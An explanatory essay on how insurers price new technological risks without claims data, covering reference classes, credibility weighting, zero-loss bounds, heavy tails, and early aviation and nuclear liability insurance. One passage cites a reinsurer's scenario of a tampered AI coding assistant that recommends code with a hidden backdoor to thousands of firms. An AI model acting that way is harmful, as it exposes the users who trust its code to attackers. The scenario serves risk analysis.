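# Choosing reference classes to price new technological risks with no loss history

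## How insurers set a price without claims data

Ratemaking is the process of setting the price of an insurance policy. It is difficult mainly because the insurer sells the policy before knowing what it will cost. For car or house insurance, the insurer can estimate that cost from the losses on thousands of similar policies over several years. A new technology has no such record, so its first insurers have to rely on past cases or existing products, and the set they use is called the reference class. The arithmetic for a product with plenty of claims is a useful starting point for seeing how much of the premium depends on the choice of reference class.

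### Frequency, severity and loading

An insurer first needs an exposure base, the unit in which it counts and charges for risk. For house insurance the unit is one house insured for one year; for injuries to workers in the United States it is usually a hundred dollars of payroll. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, take an insurer with 2,000,000 units of exposure, 100,000 claims and $300 million of losses. Claims occur at a frequency of 5% (100,000 divided by 2,000,000), and the average claim, or severity, is $3,000. Multiplying the two gives the pure premium, the expected loss per unit of exposure:

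pure premium = frequency × severity = 5% × $3,000 = $150

A premium of $150 would cover only the claims. The insurer adds a loading for expenses, profit and the capital it holds against bad years. Suppose that settling claims costs another $30 per unit, which brings the total to $180, the figure Werner and Modlin use when they build a full rate. Fixed office costs add $20, for a total of $200. Commissions and taxes take 15% of the premium, and the insurer aims to keep 5% as profit, so the remaining 80% has to cover the $200. The premium is therefore $200 / 0.80 = $250. The loss ratio, losses divided by premiums over the same period, is 150 / 250, or 60%.

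For a new product, most of these inputs are missing. The insurer has no claims from which to calculate frequency or average size. It knows its own commissions and office costs, but the allowance for profit and capital is harder to set because it depends on how much worse a bad year can be than an average one, and nobody has yet seen a bad year. Even the exposure base may be undecided. Johnson (2019), in *Pricing New Lines of Business*, a presentation to fellow actuaries, considered both the number of records a company holds and its revenue as the exposure base for cyber insurance.

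Under the US Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 53* (2017), as Johnson summarised it, an actuary with little or no loss data should consider data from similar coverages and data on the harmful events themselves, then adjust for how the new coverage differs. The standard leaves the actuary to decide what counts as similar.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability discussed this problem long before these technologies existed. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, John Venn observed that any single thing belongs to indefinitely many classes. He imagined that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it, and asked what to advise an Englishman with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem in the twentieth century, proposed using the narrowest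 class for which reliable statistics exist. However, narrowing a class usually leaves fewer cases in it, which makes its statistics less reliable.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that versions of all the main accounts of probability face the reference class problem, each in its own form, including those that treat probability as a frequency or a degree of belief. Hájek held that the versions that escape the problem do so by giving no guidance on what to expect. Hájek's remedy was to treat every probability as conditional on some description of the case. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one, but an insurer must still choose which description to use.

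The choice of data source can have a large effect on a premium. In *The Price is Right*, a training session for actuaries, Krafcheck and Pipkorn (2023) imagined a company that wants to sell medical cover by the minute to people who rent electric scooters. The policy's limit, the most the insurer will pay, is $2,000, and no competitor sells anything similar. They found two sources on how often riders get hurt. Austin's public health department had counted 190 injuries in 182,333 hours of riding, or 0.0017% per minute. A safety report from Bird, a rental company, gave 0.000037 injuries per mile, or 0.0003% per minute if a one-mile trip takes twelve minutes.

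Krafcheck and Pipkorn put the average cost of treatment at $3,700, which is above the limit, so $2,000 is a fair round figure for what the insurer would pay per injury. A twelve-minute ride then has a pure premium of about 42 cents on the Austin figures and about 7 cents on Bird's, so the insurer would expect to pay $417,000 or $74,000 over a million rides. The riders of a single city and the riders of a single operator are both reasonable reference classes.

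Trip length does not explain the gap. The City of Austin's *Dockless Electric Scooter-Related Injuries Study* (2019) recorded 936,110 trips and 891,121 miles alongside the hours, so the average trip was just under a mile and just under twelve minutes, almost exactly what Krafcheck and Pipkorn assumed for Bird. The difference must come from the riders, the streets or what each source counted as an injury. Krafcheck and Pipkorn added that studies based on hospital visits miss minor accidents and so probably understate frequency and overstate severity, and that people may seek treatment more readily once they are insured.

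Insurers of established products face a milder form of the same problem. In an example that Werner and Modlin adapted from the actuary Joseph Boor, an insurer wants supporting evidence for one small class of customers whose pure premium last year was $50. The pure premium is $64 for the same class over three years, $55 for the wider group it belongs to, and $74 for the whole company. Werner and Modlin preferred the $55 because the wider group contains similar customers, its figure barely changes over three years, and it is close to the class's own result. An insurer of a new technology cannot make that last comparison because it has no claims from the class itself.

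Boor recommends choosing evidence that is accurate, unbiased, independent of the insurer's own data, available, easy to compute and logically related to the risk. Availability and ease of computation don't show that a class resembles the new risk, but an actuary under pressure to file a rate can still choose a class for those reasons. A regulator will usually accept a class with an obvious logical link more readily than a better one that is hard to explain.

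*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can keep the problem small across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case. A car insurer with two million policies makes enough predictions to check its classes against results and redraw them. Someone pricing the first few examples of a new machine is much closer to the individual case.

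Planners of large projects use the same idea, which they call reference class forecasting. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo recommended that managers take an "outside view", estimating a project's cost from the record of similar past projects instead of from its own plan. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies infrastructure planning, turned this into a procedure in which the planner chooses a class of completed projects, finds the distribution of their cost overruns, and places the new project in it. A rail planner can look up many finished railways, but the method is weaker when the class is small or people disagree about which class to use, as is usual with a new technology.

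### What an insurer can borrow

An insurer that has picked an older product as its guide can borrow that product's loss rate, policy wording, exposure base or price, separately or together. Errors in each are discovered in different ways.

An insurer that borrows a loss rate assumes that the new product will fail about as often, or as expensively, as the old one. In the scooter example, the rate comes from medical studies instead of another insurer's claims. Insurers can eventually check this assumption against claims on the new product and correct it.

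Policy wording determines which losses the insurer has promised to pay. In another of Krafcheck and Pipkorn's examples, a company insures cars that their owners rent to strangers by the hour. It uses forms much like an ordinary private car policy's and the same table of price differences between customers, then looks for extra factors such as the time of day. An older policy that neither names nor excludes a new risk can also cover it without anyone having decided that it should, which insurers call silent cover.

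Early factory insurance shows that insurers can reuse a policy's wording for a new risk even when the old loss rate does not carry over. Lior (2023), in *Innovating Liability*, recounted how British fire insurers of the late eighteenth century charged the first factories premiums they had worked out for domestic workshops, although a factory concentrated far more value in one place. The historian Robin Pearson, whom Lior cites, found that from the 1790s frequent mill and warehouse fires often left premiums short of losses. Insurers gathered new information and raised their premiums, but kept the underlying policy.

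The exposure base determines how the premium grows as the technology spreads, and whether it grows in step with the risk. Under the actuarial standard that Johnson summarised, a new exposure base should be strongly related to cost and have practical qualities, such as being objectively measurable and easy to verify. These aims can conflict. For example, a company's revenue is easy to check but may have little to do with how many sensitive records it could lose.

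The quickest way to set a price is to borrow a competitor's, which actuaries call the "me-too" method. In Krafcheck and Pipkorn's car insurance example, a new insurer starts from a competitor's rate and multiplies it by 1.031 because its own expenses and profit take 35% of premium instead of 33%. It then multiplies by 0.960 because the competitor cut its rate by only 1% when its own analysis indicated a 5% cut. A final factor of 0.941 allows for two years of falling claims costs relative to premiums. The result, 0.931 times the competitor's rate, is given to three decimal places but uses no claims data from the new insurer.

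Werner and Modlin warned that competitors' rates reflect marketing, judgement and the regulatory process as well as expected losses, and that a competitor may choose its customers or settle claims differently. They also accepted that a new company often has no workable alternative to copying prices. The danger is greatest when the product is new to everyone, because if each insurer copies the one before, a whole market can settle on a price based on one underwriter's guess, and agreement among competitors then looks like evidence that the price is right. Insurers of early aircraft, nuclear plants, computer networks and automated vehicles have drawn on these four sources in different mixtures.

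### What a clean record shows

After a year or two the insurer may have some experience but no losses. Zero is too low an estimate of the loss frequency, but statisticians have a simple rule for setting an upper limit on it. If each unit of exposure independently has a probability p of a loss, the probability of no losses in n units is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives pn ≈ 3, because ln(0.05) is about −3, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet encountered, provided that n is above 30.

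Suppose 1,500 delivery drones each fly for a year without a claim. The true claim rate could still be as high as 3/1,500, or 0.2% a year. If an average claim would cost $50,000, the annual pure premium is between $0 and $100 per drone. Ten times as many drone-years without a claim would lower the upper figure to $10. This assumes next year's drones will resemble last year's and fly in similar conditions, which is often untrue of a new technology.

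The bound is the highest loss rate consistent with the record, and using it as an estimate causes problems. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds. Suppose that a drone can cause a loss by battery fire, collision or dropped cargo, and that none has occurred in 1,500 drone-years. Adding a separate bound of 0.2% for each gives 0.6%, yet the same record supports a bound of 0.2% for all three together. The first paper recommends being candid about what one already believes, by starting from an informed prior estimate and updating it. For an insurer, the prior estimate comes from the reference class.

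### Credibility and judgement rating

Actuaries do this updating with credibility, the weight from 0 to 1 that an insurer gives to its own claims experience as against its prior estimate. In the version named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, the weight and the resulting estimate are:

Z = n / (n + k)

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × prior estimate

The number of observations is n. The constant k is the variance of a typical risk's results due to chance, divided by the variance of the true differences between risks. When k is large, the insurer needs more observations before giving its own results much weight. In Werner and Modlin's example the two variances are 2.00 and 0.50, so k = 4. With 21 observations, Z is 21/(21 + 4), or 0.84. The insurer's own experience gives a pure premium of $200 and the prior estimate is $225, so the blended figure is 0.84 × $200 + 0.16 × $225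 = $204.

The same formula shows how long a bad choice of reference class affects the price. Suppose a second actuary had chosen a class with a pure premium of $450, and the insurer's own experience averages $200 throughout.

| Observations (n) | Weight on own experience (Z) | Estimate from a $225 prior | Estimate from a $450 prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $225 | $450 |
| 1 | 0.20 | $220 | $400 |
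| 4 | 0.50 | $212.50 | $325 |
| 21 | 0.84 | $204 | $240 |
| 96 | 0.96 | $201 | $210 |

At the start, the whole premium comes from the reference class. The disagreement halves when n equals k, and after 96 observations it hardly matters. With a new technology, the insurer also has to guess k, because measuring how much risks differ takes data on many risks. Werner and Modlin noted that k can be hard to calculate even for established products. The formula also assumes that the underlying risk stays the same while the observations build up.

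Insurers must wait longer for enough data when losses are rare. Werner and Modlin described a stricter rule, more common in practice, that gives full weight to an insurer's own data only after 1,082 claims. If all claims are the same size, that number gives a 90% chance that the result lies within 5% of its expected value. Reaching it takes 21,640 units of exposure at a claim frequency of 5%, and nearly 11 million at one claim per 10,000 units.

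Until claims data arrive, many insurers rely on judgement rating, setting a price for each risk from an underwriter's opinion instead of a published table based on claims. According to IRMI's glossary entry *judgment rates*, the practice is most common where there are too few similar units of exposure to produce statistically credible rates. Marine insurers have long used it. Robertson's *Ocean Marine Rate Making* described cargo underwriters as individualists with little wish to pool what they knew.

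Judgement also enters calculations that look more formal. For the scooter product, Krafcheck and Pipkorn suggested a contingency factor, an extra percentage for uncertainty. They said it could be chosen by testing how sensitive the rate is to its assumptions, or by "gut / judgment". An experienced underwriter may notice things about a risk that aren't in any table, but judgement improves only with feedback, and an underwriter gets very little feedback on something that fails once in fifty years.

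### Heavy tails, accumulation and uncertainty

Credibility methods and judgement both correct a first guess as losses come in. This fails when most of the expected loss comes from events too rare to appear in the record. Actuaries call such a loss distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total.

Suppose that each unit of a product has a 5% chance a year of a $1,000 loss and a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 million loss. The small losses add $50 to the pure premium and the large one adds $100, for a correct total of $150. An insurer that covers 20,000 units for five years has about a 90% chance of never seeing the large loss. Its records will show a pure premium of about $50, and credibility weighting will pull the price towards that figure however good the original estimate was. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound that is too loose to help much.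 After 100,000 unit-years without a catastrophe, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which would put the catastrophe's share of the pure premium at $3,000 instead of $100.

Accumulation, in which one event causes claims on many policies, makes the formulas overstate the evidence because they treat each unit as a separate trial. If 10,000 customers run the same software for a year and it does not fail, the insurer has something much closer to one observation of that software than to 10,000. The insurer also cannot rely on a large number of policies to smooth its results, because one failure may cause all the claims at once.

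In August 2026, the reinsurer Gen Re gave the example of an insurer that has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. About 2% of its customers suffer an ordinary incident each year at an average cost of $250,000, so it expects to pay $50 million. Gen Re then supposes that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and that someone has tampered with the underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden way in for attackers. The insurer could lose up to 4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion, or about 53 years of premiums. No insurer's loss record contains such an event, so the insurer has no observed frequency from which to calculate an expected loss.

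Gen Re described the two parts of this portfolio using a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between "risk", where the probabilities are known or measurable, and "uncertainty", where they are not. Gen Re illustrated it with two urns, a device it took from Daniel Ellsberg. One holds 20 marbles, exactly one of them amber, so a bet on drawing amber has a fair price. The other holds 20 marbles in an unknown mixture. Gen Re compared ordinary incidents to the first urn and the compromised assistant to the second, and argued that any number a model returns for the second reflects the model's own assumptions.

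As many statisticians would point out, a person can always state a probability, however weak the evidence, and an insurer who quotes any price for a risk with unknown odds has implicitly done so. But an insurer cannot use a probability with no evidence behind it to decide how much capital to hold, and no claims will arrive in time to correct it. Choosing a reference class lets the insurer treat the new risk as one with known odds, but the resulting estimate is reliable only to the extent that the old cases resemble the new one.

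Where no reference class is good enough, Gen Re advised relying on the policy wording instead of the rate. In the example, capping losses from any shared software source at $100,000 per policy would reduce the insurer's maximum loss from $8 billion to $400 million, about 267% of a year's premium. The insurer can calculate this maximum without estimating a probability. Under the cap, customers would bear up to $7.6 billion of losses that the original policies would have covered.

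## Early aviation: from ship and motor policies to rates per mile

The first aircraft insurers had no claims history, and they borrowed much of their vocabulary from ship policies and their liability wording from motor policies. Neither source provided a loss rate that fitted flying, so for more than twenty years underwriters priced aircraft mainly by judgement. The claims of the 1930s then tested how well the borrowed terms worked.

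### The first policies at Lloyd's

Lloyd's is a London insurance market, originally for shipping, in which groups of underwriters share risks. When its underwriters first insured a car, in 1904, they described it as a "ship navigating on land", according to the market's own history, *Sweeping change, new standards*. Early aircraft policies also used marine language, and insurers still call the aircraft itself the "hull", a term IRMI traces to that language.

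Sources date the first aircraft policy anywhere from 1908 to 1913. Lloyd's gives 1911 and IRMI gives 1912. Christopher Johnson's law thesis, *Aviation Insurance* (1980), cites authorities for every year from 1908 to 1912 except 1909. Rosenkrans's article for aviation safety managers, *Premium Influence (Expanded Version)* (2007), cites a 1920 source for 1913. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as an aviation policy. In October 1910, Lloyd's underwriters accepted up to £100,000 of liability for an air race at Belmont Park, New York. The premium was £500, a rate on line (the premium divided by the limit) of 0.5%. The 1911 date fits the first standard form, which Johnson calls the White Wings Policy.

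The 1911 policy covered only liability for people and property outside the aircraft. Forced landings in farmers' fields were common and drew crowds of sightseers. London underwriters considered the aircraft themselves too risky to insure. The marine influence was therefore mainly in the wording. Lloyd's does not attribute the policy to marine underwriters, and its history links early aviation insurance to Cuthbert Heath, who introduced non-marine policies to the market.

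According to Lloyd's, its underwriters stopped selling aviation policies a year later, after bad weather caused a series of crashes. This is consistent with IRMI's statement that insurers wrote few such policies before the First World War. Lloyd's gives no premiums or claims for the period, so it is unclear whether the price was too low or the underwriters had a bad year.

Heath tried again in 1919 with the British Aviation Insurance Association, which closed in 1921 because its managers saw "no immediate future in aviation insurance". An American association of insurers practically disbanded over the same years, after loss ratios that Sweeney (1928), in *Aircraft Insurance*, put as high as 200%. Johnson blames the London losses of the early 1920s on premium cuts as new underwriters entered the market, so competition may have contributed as much to those losses as ignorance of the risk.

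### The Travelers policy of 1919

The Travelers Insurance Company, an American insurer, began selling aircraft policies on 1 May 1919. Walter Cowles of the Travelers explained the reasoning to a meeting of actuaries that year. In his published paper, *Aircraft Insurance*, he compared aircraft with railways, trolley cars and automobiles, and decided that the automobile came closest. Aircraft and automobiles had both started out as unreliable playthings for sportsmen. The Travelers' liability wording followed the motor policy, which Sweeney later called its "parent".

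The company charged $125 a year for each aircraft. Of this, $50 was for injuries to the public, up to $5,000 per person and $10,000 per accident, and $75 was for property damage up to $1,000. Stunt flying, demonstration or instruction added 60%. Cowles knew of no actuarial reason for the basic rate or the surcharge, and called them "a pure matter of conjecture". The company charged more for property because it expected forced landings to damage crops, trees and animals more often than they injured people. But after a few months, several people had claimed for injuries and very few for property, and the injury rate looked too low.

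Collision cover was one of two parts of the motor policy that did not carry over to aircraft. The Travelers left it out because "every landing of an aircraft, whether forced or intended, is a collision", and excluding landings would have left cover of little value.

The other was liability to passengers. IRMI says that the 1919 policy included this as a separate cover, but Cowles knew of no American company that offered it, and Sweeney dates the Travelers' first passenger liability cover to spring 1928. Cowles and Sweeney are the better sources because they were contemporaries. Until then, passengers could buy their own accident insurance, at $5 a day for $5,000 of cover. Sweeney wrote that underwriters usually insisted that the passenger risk was an unknown quantity.

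Only one group of rates in 1919 made much use of flying records. Many states required employers to insure their workers against injury, and the Travelers' actuaries priced this cover for pilots from the War Department's records of wartime training. They left out stunt flying and half of the collisions, which they attributed to crowded training fields, and arrived at 23 deaths and 14 other injuries per 100,000 flying hours. They doubled the 14 to 28 because they suspected that commanders had not reported minor injuries. They also assumed that a civilian pilot would fly 400 hours a year, twice the military figure:

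expected deaths per pilot per year = 23 / 100,000 × 400 = 0.092

expected other injuries per pilot per year = 28 / 100,000 × 400 = 0.112

The actuaries then halved the usual proportion of deaths that left a fully dependent family, from 705 in 932 to 352 in 932. Cowles admitted they did this almost from necessity, to keep the rate from being prohibitive. The final premiums ran from $195 to $410 per pilot, depending on the state. By 1928, Sweeney reported, the underwriters who had made these rates said they consistently lost money on them. Insurers were also losing money on workers' injuries in other industries, so the aviation assumptions may not fully explain these losses. Even the rates with the most data behind them rested on several guesses.

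### The pools of the 1920s

One aircraft could be a large part of an insurer's aviation business. Sweeney described a new $80,000 passenger plane that underwriters insured at five o'clock on a Monday and that burned at four the next day. In 1933, Comstock's *Aviation Casualty Insurance* compiled filings covering most of the American market, with aviation premiums of $498,029 for 1928. The plane's value equalled about 16% of that total.

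Insurers responded by forming pools, in which each member takes a fixed share of every risk, as nuclear insurers did later. About 90 companies formed a Scandinavian pool in 1919, before the region had an airline. The British Aviation Insurance Group was founded in London on 9 August 1924, according to *From Biplanes to Drones*, a history by its successor, Global Aerospace. An underwriter recalled in The European's *Lead lines* that the group's founder, Captain Charles Lamplugh, was a young pilot who wanted to spread an unpredictable risk among several insurers.

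Three American pools followed in 1928 and 1929: the United States Aviation Underwriters, Associated Aviation Underwriters and Aero Insurance Underwriters. Reed Chambers and David Beebe founded the first after failing to find American cover for an airline. By 1933 each pool had between 33 and 37 member companies. Comstock thought large groups could handle aviation better than even the strongest single company, because an accident severe enough to kill one passenger would probably kill everyone on board.

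Pooling divided each loss among more companies but did not help them decide what to charge. Brokers took the same aircraft to each pool in turn and asked it to undercut the last quotation. In June 1932, at the request of the New York Insurance Department, the pools formed a Board of Aviation Underwriters to stabilise prices. Its rating committee met every morning, considered each aircraft individually and set a minimum below which no member would quote. The committee still rated by judgement, but it could now consult the members' combined experience.

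### Five classes and the pilot's hours

Barbara Woodward's *Aviation Insurance* (1938) described the pools' rates and published their claims. The United States had only 9,152 licensed aircraft, worth from under $1,000 to $750,000 each, and 386 of them belonged to scheduled airlines. Insurers sorted aircraft into five classes by use: private pleasure, company planes carrying staff, commercial flying services such as charter and instruction, manufacturers, and scheduled airlines. Crash cover cost about 12% of a plane's value each year for a private owner and 18% for a flying school, and the owner bore the first 10% of any loss.

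These crash rates were for pilots with more than 500 flying hours, and liability cover also cost more for novices. A private owner with over 250 hours paid $50 a year to cover injuries to people on the ground and $30 for each passenger seat. An owner with under 100 hours paid $70 and $60. Government figures gave some support for charging novices more. Pilot error accounted for 55% of 1,075 accidents outside the scheduled airlines in the second half of 1937, but only about 18% of airline accidents that year.

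Cowles predicted in 1919 that rates would depend on an aircraft's construction and never on the pilot's personal qualities. By 1938 the advisory rates varied with the pilot's experience and had no set adjustment for construction, although underwriters considered construction when they quoted.

### Charging by the mile

For a private plane, the exposure base was one aircraft insured for one year, like the car-year in motor insurance. Comstock thought this unsuitable for airlines and compared them to motor fleets, whose premiums were proportional to use. Woodward stated the underlying principle that the hazard depends directly on the amount of flying. This was also true for private owners, but they had no comparable records, whereas airlines already reported the miles and hours they flew.

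The airline rates used two kinds of mile. Insurers charged for injury and damage on the ground per aeroplane mile, because a full plane is about as dangerous to the people below as an empty one. They charged for passenger liability per passenger mile, meaning one passenger flown one mile, because each extra passenger is another possible claim. Comstock's example was a flight of 200 miles with eight passengers, or 200 aeroplane miles and 1,600 passenger miles. At the rates that Woodward gives as a guide for smaller airlines, with the lowest limits, the flight would cost:

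- Injury to people on the ground: 200 × $0.001 = $0.20
- Damage to property: 200 × $0.00075 = $0.15
- Injury to passengers: 1,600 × $0.00225 = $3.60

Passengers accounted for about 91% of the liability premium. An airline could not know its mileage in advance, so it paid a deposit and settled the difference after an audit.

### What the claims showed, 1932–37

Woodward published the pools' premiums and claims for policies sold from 1932 to 1937. She took 60% as the permissible loss ratio, which left 40% for expenses and profit.

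| Liability cover | Scheduled airlines | All other flying | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to people on the ground | 12.2% | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| Damage to other people's property | 14.3% | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| Injury to passengers | 102.4% | 53.8% | 92.6% |
| All liability | 87.6% | 26.9% | 66.8% |

Dividing liability cover as motor policies did separated two very different risks. A single liability policy would have had a loss ratio of 66.8%, a little over the target, and its insurers might have raised every rate slightly. The separate figures show that cover for people on the ground cost nearly seven times what its claims justified, while rates for airline passenger cover needed to rise by about 70%. The early injury claims that had worried Cowles were a poor guide to ground risk once pilots and aircraft had improved.

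Even so, six years of low losses could not establish the cost of ground cover, because an aircraft might hit a crowded building. Rosenkrans reported in 2007 that payments to third parties had been almost negligible for airline accidents overall, but that some scenarios could be catastrophic. The bombing of a Boeing 747 over Lockerbie in 1988 killed 11 people on the ground.

Passenger cover was much more volatile. The airlines' loss ratio was 33% in 1933 and 179% in 1934. Comstock described a plane with eight seats insured for $20,000 each, so one crash could cost $160,000, more than half of all airline passenger premiums in 1934. Charging per passenger mile made the premium grow with the number of people carried, but one crash could still kill everyone on board.

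One bad crash does not explain the whole result, because airline passenger cover missed the 60% target in five of the six years. Flying services, which mostly used smaller planes, did even worse on passengers, at 122%, while company planes were at 3%. The price was too low for operators that carried paying passengers, whatever the size of their aircraft.

Another practice borrowed from motor insurance may have contributed. Insurers set a basic rate for a low limit and raised it by a percentage for higher limits. In Woodward's example, raising the limit per passenger from $5,000 to $20,000 multiplied the premium by only 1.66. This method works when most injuries cost far less than the limit, but Cowles had expected a much larger share of aircraft injuries to be fatal.

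A rough calculation shows the possible effect of raising the limit from $5,000 to $20,000. Comstock estimated one passenger death for every 4 million passenger miles. At $0.00225 a mile, those miles bring in $9,000 in premiums, of which 60%, or $5,400, is available for claims. That covers one claim at the $5,000 limit. With the higher limit, the same miles bring in $14,940, which leaves $8,964 for a claim of up to $20,000. Neither Woodward's example nor the published results can confirm this explanation, because the example was a company plane, not an airliner, and the results combine low and high limits.

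Claimants also had to prove negligence. In 1937 a federal court in Wyoming dismissed a suit against United Air Lines over a passenger's death, reasoning that aircraft could crash without anyone being negligent. Insurers lost money on passenger cover even with this protection. The pools gradually raised their rates, and one of the three temporarily stopped insuring scheduled airlines.

The results also reversed the impression given by earlier figures. According to Comstock, in 1930 and 1931 insurers paid out slightly more than they received in premiums for aircraft damage, but only 33% and 20% of premiums for liability. From 1932 to 1937, coverage for aircraft damage had a loss ratio of 44%, well below the target. Comstock had warned that the early liability figures meant little because they left out unsettled lawsuits, which tend to grow.

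### The puzzle of personal accident cover

Personal accident policies paid a fixed sum if the policyholder died in a crash, whoever was at fault. Insurers charged $1.80 per $1,000 of cover for a year's travel on scheduled airlines. Woodward checked this rate against the traffic of 1937, when the airlines carried 1,267,580 passengers and 51 died.

Many of those passengers were the same people flying again. About 200,000 people had flown once, for the first time. Woodward assumed that the rest had made two and a half to three journeys each, or about 400,000 people, for a total of 600,000. The death rate was therefore 51 in 600,000, or one in 11,765:

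expected cost per $1,000 of cover = $1,000 / 11,765 = $0.085

The rate was about 21 times the expected cost, so the loss ratio should have been under 5%. Yet for 1935 to 1937 the insurers incurred $341,481 of losses on $331,641 of premiums, a loss ratio of 103%. These figures combine scheduled and non-scheduled flying.

Woodward attributed the loss to too few people buying the cover to spread the risk. The swings in the loss ratio, from 235% in 1935 to 12% in 1936 and 98% in 1937, fit this explanation. With premiums of only about $110,000 a year, a few deaths among heavily insured people could turn a good year into a very bad one. The mix of flying also matters, because claims on non-scheduled flights may account for much of the loss. Cover for those flights cost $15 to $35 per $1,000.

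The average passenger may also have been the wrong reference class for the people who bought policies. The risk of death per journey was about one in 24,900, which makes expected claims four cents per $1,000 of cover. A premium of $1.80 therefore pays the expected claims of somebody who makes 45 journeys a year, with nothing left for expenses. A salesman who flew every week had much more reason to buy than a family taking one holiday flight. Comstock cited one airline's survey in which 80% of passengers were business executives, buyers, salesmen and engineers. The policy charged frequent and occasional flyers the same, a problem that liability insurance avoided by charging per passenger-mile.

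### Aviation's own record, and the judgement that remains

No single year marks aviation's move to rates based on its own claims. Woodward wrote that the time for an actuarial basis had not yet arrived, and that underwriters used the pools' statistics only as a guide. In reply, Mills (1939), in *Aviation Insurance [Discussion]*, agreed that statistics had played little part but expected them to become as important as in other kinds of liability insurance. British insurers were moving the same way, and a 1935 newspaper report, *Aviation Insurance*, said that the pool founded in 1924 had cut its premiums as experience accumulated. Yet as late as 1991, Abdel-Bary's doctoral thesis, *New model for aviation hull insurance rating applying credibility theory*, proposed credibility theory as a new way to rate aircraft.

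Airline insurers now have a long record but few claims. *The Aviation and Space Insurance Market* (Harding, Hart and colleagues, 2000) puts total losses of airliners at around 20 a year worldwide. At that rate, the whole industry would take 54 years to produce the 1,082 claims that the stricter credibility rule requires, and the aircraft in the last year would be very different from those in the first.

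A single airline has far fewer crashes to price from. Salam, in *Estimating the Cost of Commercial Airlines Catastrophes*, found 1.22 crashes per million departures between 1980 and 2001, counting only those that destroyed the aircraft. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 departures a year would expect one about every eight years and would have a 54% chance of none in any five-year period. Its own claims would therefore understate its risk if it had not crashed and overstate it if it had. Salam recommended simulating losses from industry accident rates and the airline's current fleet, routes and passengers.

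Underwriters must still decide which aircraft to group together. The MD-11, a wide-body airliner, had 5 losses in about 0.8 million departures, or 6.54 per million, compared with 1.29 per million for early models of the Airbus A300. Salam found the difference significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, and added that the losses might reflect particular operators rather than the aircraft. An underwriter could reasonably give the MD-11 its own class or leave it with other wide-body aircraft.

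The passenger mile has outlasted the rates of the 1930s. Harding and colleagues describe insurers basing liability rates on passengers multiplied by kilometres flown, and hull rates on the value of the fleet. Salam preferred to count departures because crashes cluster around take-off and landing, but got much the same results from hours or miles because the three measures are closely correlated.

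Insurers still rely on judgement because they have few customers and the potential losses are very large. Fewer than 500 customers provided half of the aviation premium expected in 2000. A collision between two full Boeing 747s on flights from the United States could have cost over $3 billion, more than the whole market's premium of about $2.8 billion. In Rosenkrans's article, Nick Brown of Global Aerospace explained that the company's models used fleet values, passenger numbers, departures and safety equipment, along with more subjective views of an airline's safety culture. Several insurers share the risk of each airline and each has its own method, so the final premium reflects both their opinions and market forces.

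Market forces can affect premium rates more than the claims record does. Harding and colleagues found little correlation between airline premium rates and claims. Over 1998 and 1999, airlines paid about $2 billion in premiums and insurers faced about $3.3 billion in claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re had published a model forecasting that hull rates would be 35% lower in 1998 than in 1995, but they were 68% lower. Between 2003 and 2017, according to The European, airline premiums fell by 64% while passenger numbers rose by 139%, which cut the cost of insurance per passenger by 85%. Some underwriters began predicting a recovery in late 2005, but rates did not start to rise until 2018.

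## Nuclear liability: pricing a disaster that had never happened

Aircraft crashed often enough that their first insurers had claims within months. In the 1950s, by contrast, American insurers had to price liability for reactor accidents, which had never injured a member of the public in the United States. They also had to offer much higher limits than any liability insurer had sold before. They looked at several older risks, but their prices came closest to what a bank charges for promising a loan.

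### The first $60 million

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and run reactors. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, a 1959 paper for actuaries, Butler recalled that insurers soon received serious enquiries about liability limits of $50 million to $100 million. At the time a limit of $5 million was "a big deal", and Butler guessed that the whole market, in America and abroad, could offer $20 million or less on any one risk. Reactor owners wanted higher limits because a bad accident could do far more than $20 million of damage, and they could not cover the rest from their own assets.

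Insurance executives appointed by the US Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem concluded that only pools could raise such sums. In spring 1956 insurers formed two liability pools, one for companies owned by shareholders and one for mutual companies, which are owned by their policyholders. The shareholder pool asked every shareholder-owned company that sold the relevant kind of liability insurance for at least $25,000 per risk. By 1959 it had 141 members and could offer $46.5 million, while the mutual pool had 105 members and could offer $13.5 million. Together they could insure one reactor for $60 million. About 30% of this came from reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, so the average member was risking roughly $170,000.

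As a condition of membership, insurers agreed to cover reactors and other hazardous nuclear plants only through the pools. Earlier American pools had let members hand over only the risks they did not want to keep, and those pools lost money. Members also needed to know that an accident would not lead to claims under their other policies, such as one held by the maker of a faulty valve. From March 1958 insurers added a nuclear exclusion to business liability policies, and three months later they added a shorter one to household and family car policies. These exclusions removed most silent cover for reactor accidents before any claim had tested it.

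In return, the pools' policy covered anyone who might be liable for an accident at the plant, except the US government. This included designers, suppliers and, in Butler's example, the owner of an aircraft that crashed into the reactor. Concentrating liability in one policy also let reinsurers commit money to the pools without worrying that they would have to pay for the same accident again through hundreds of ordinary policies.

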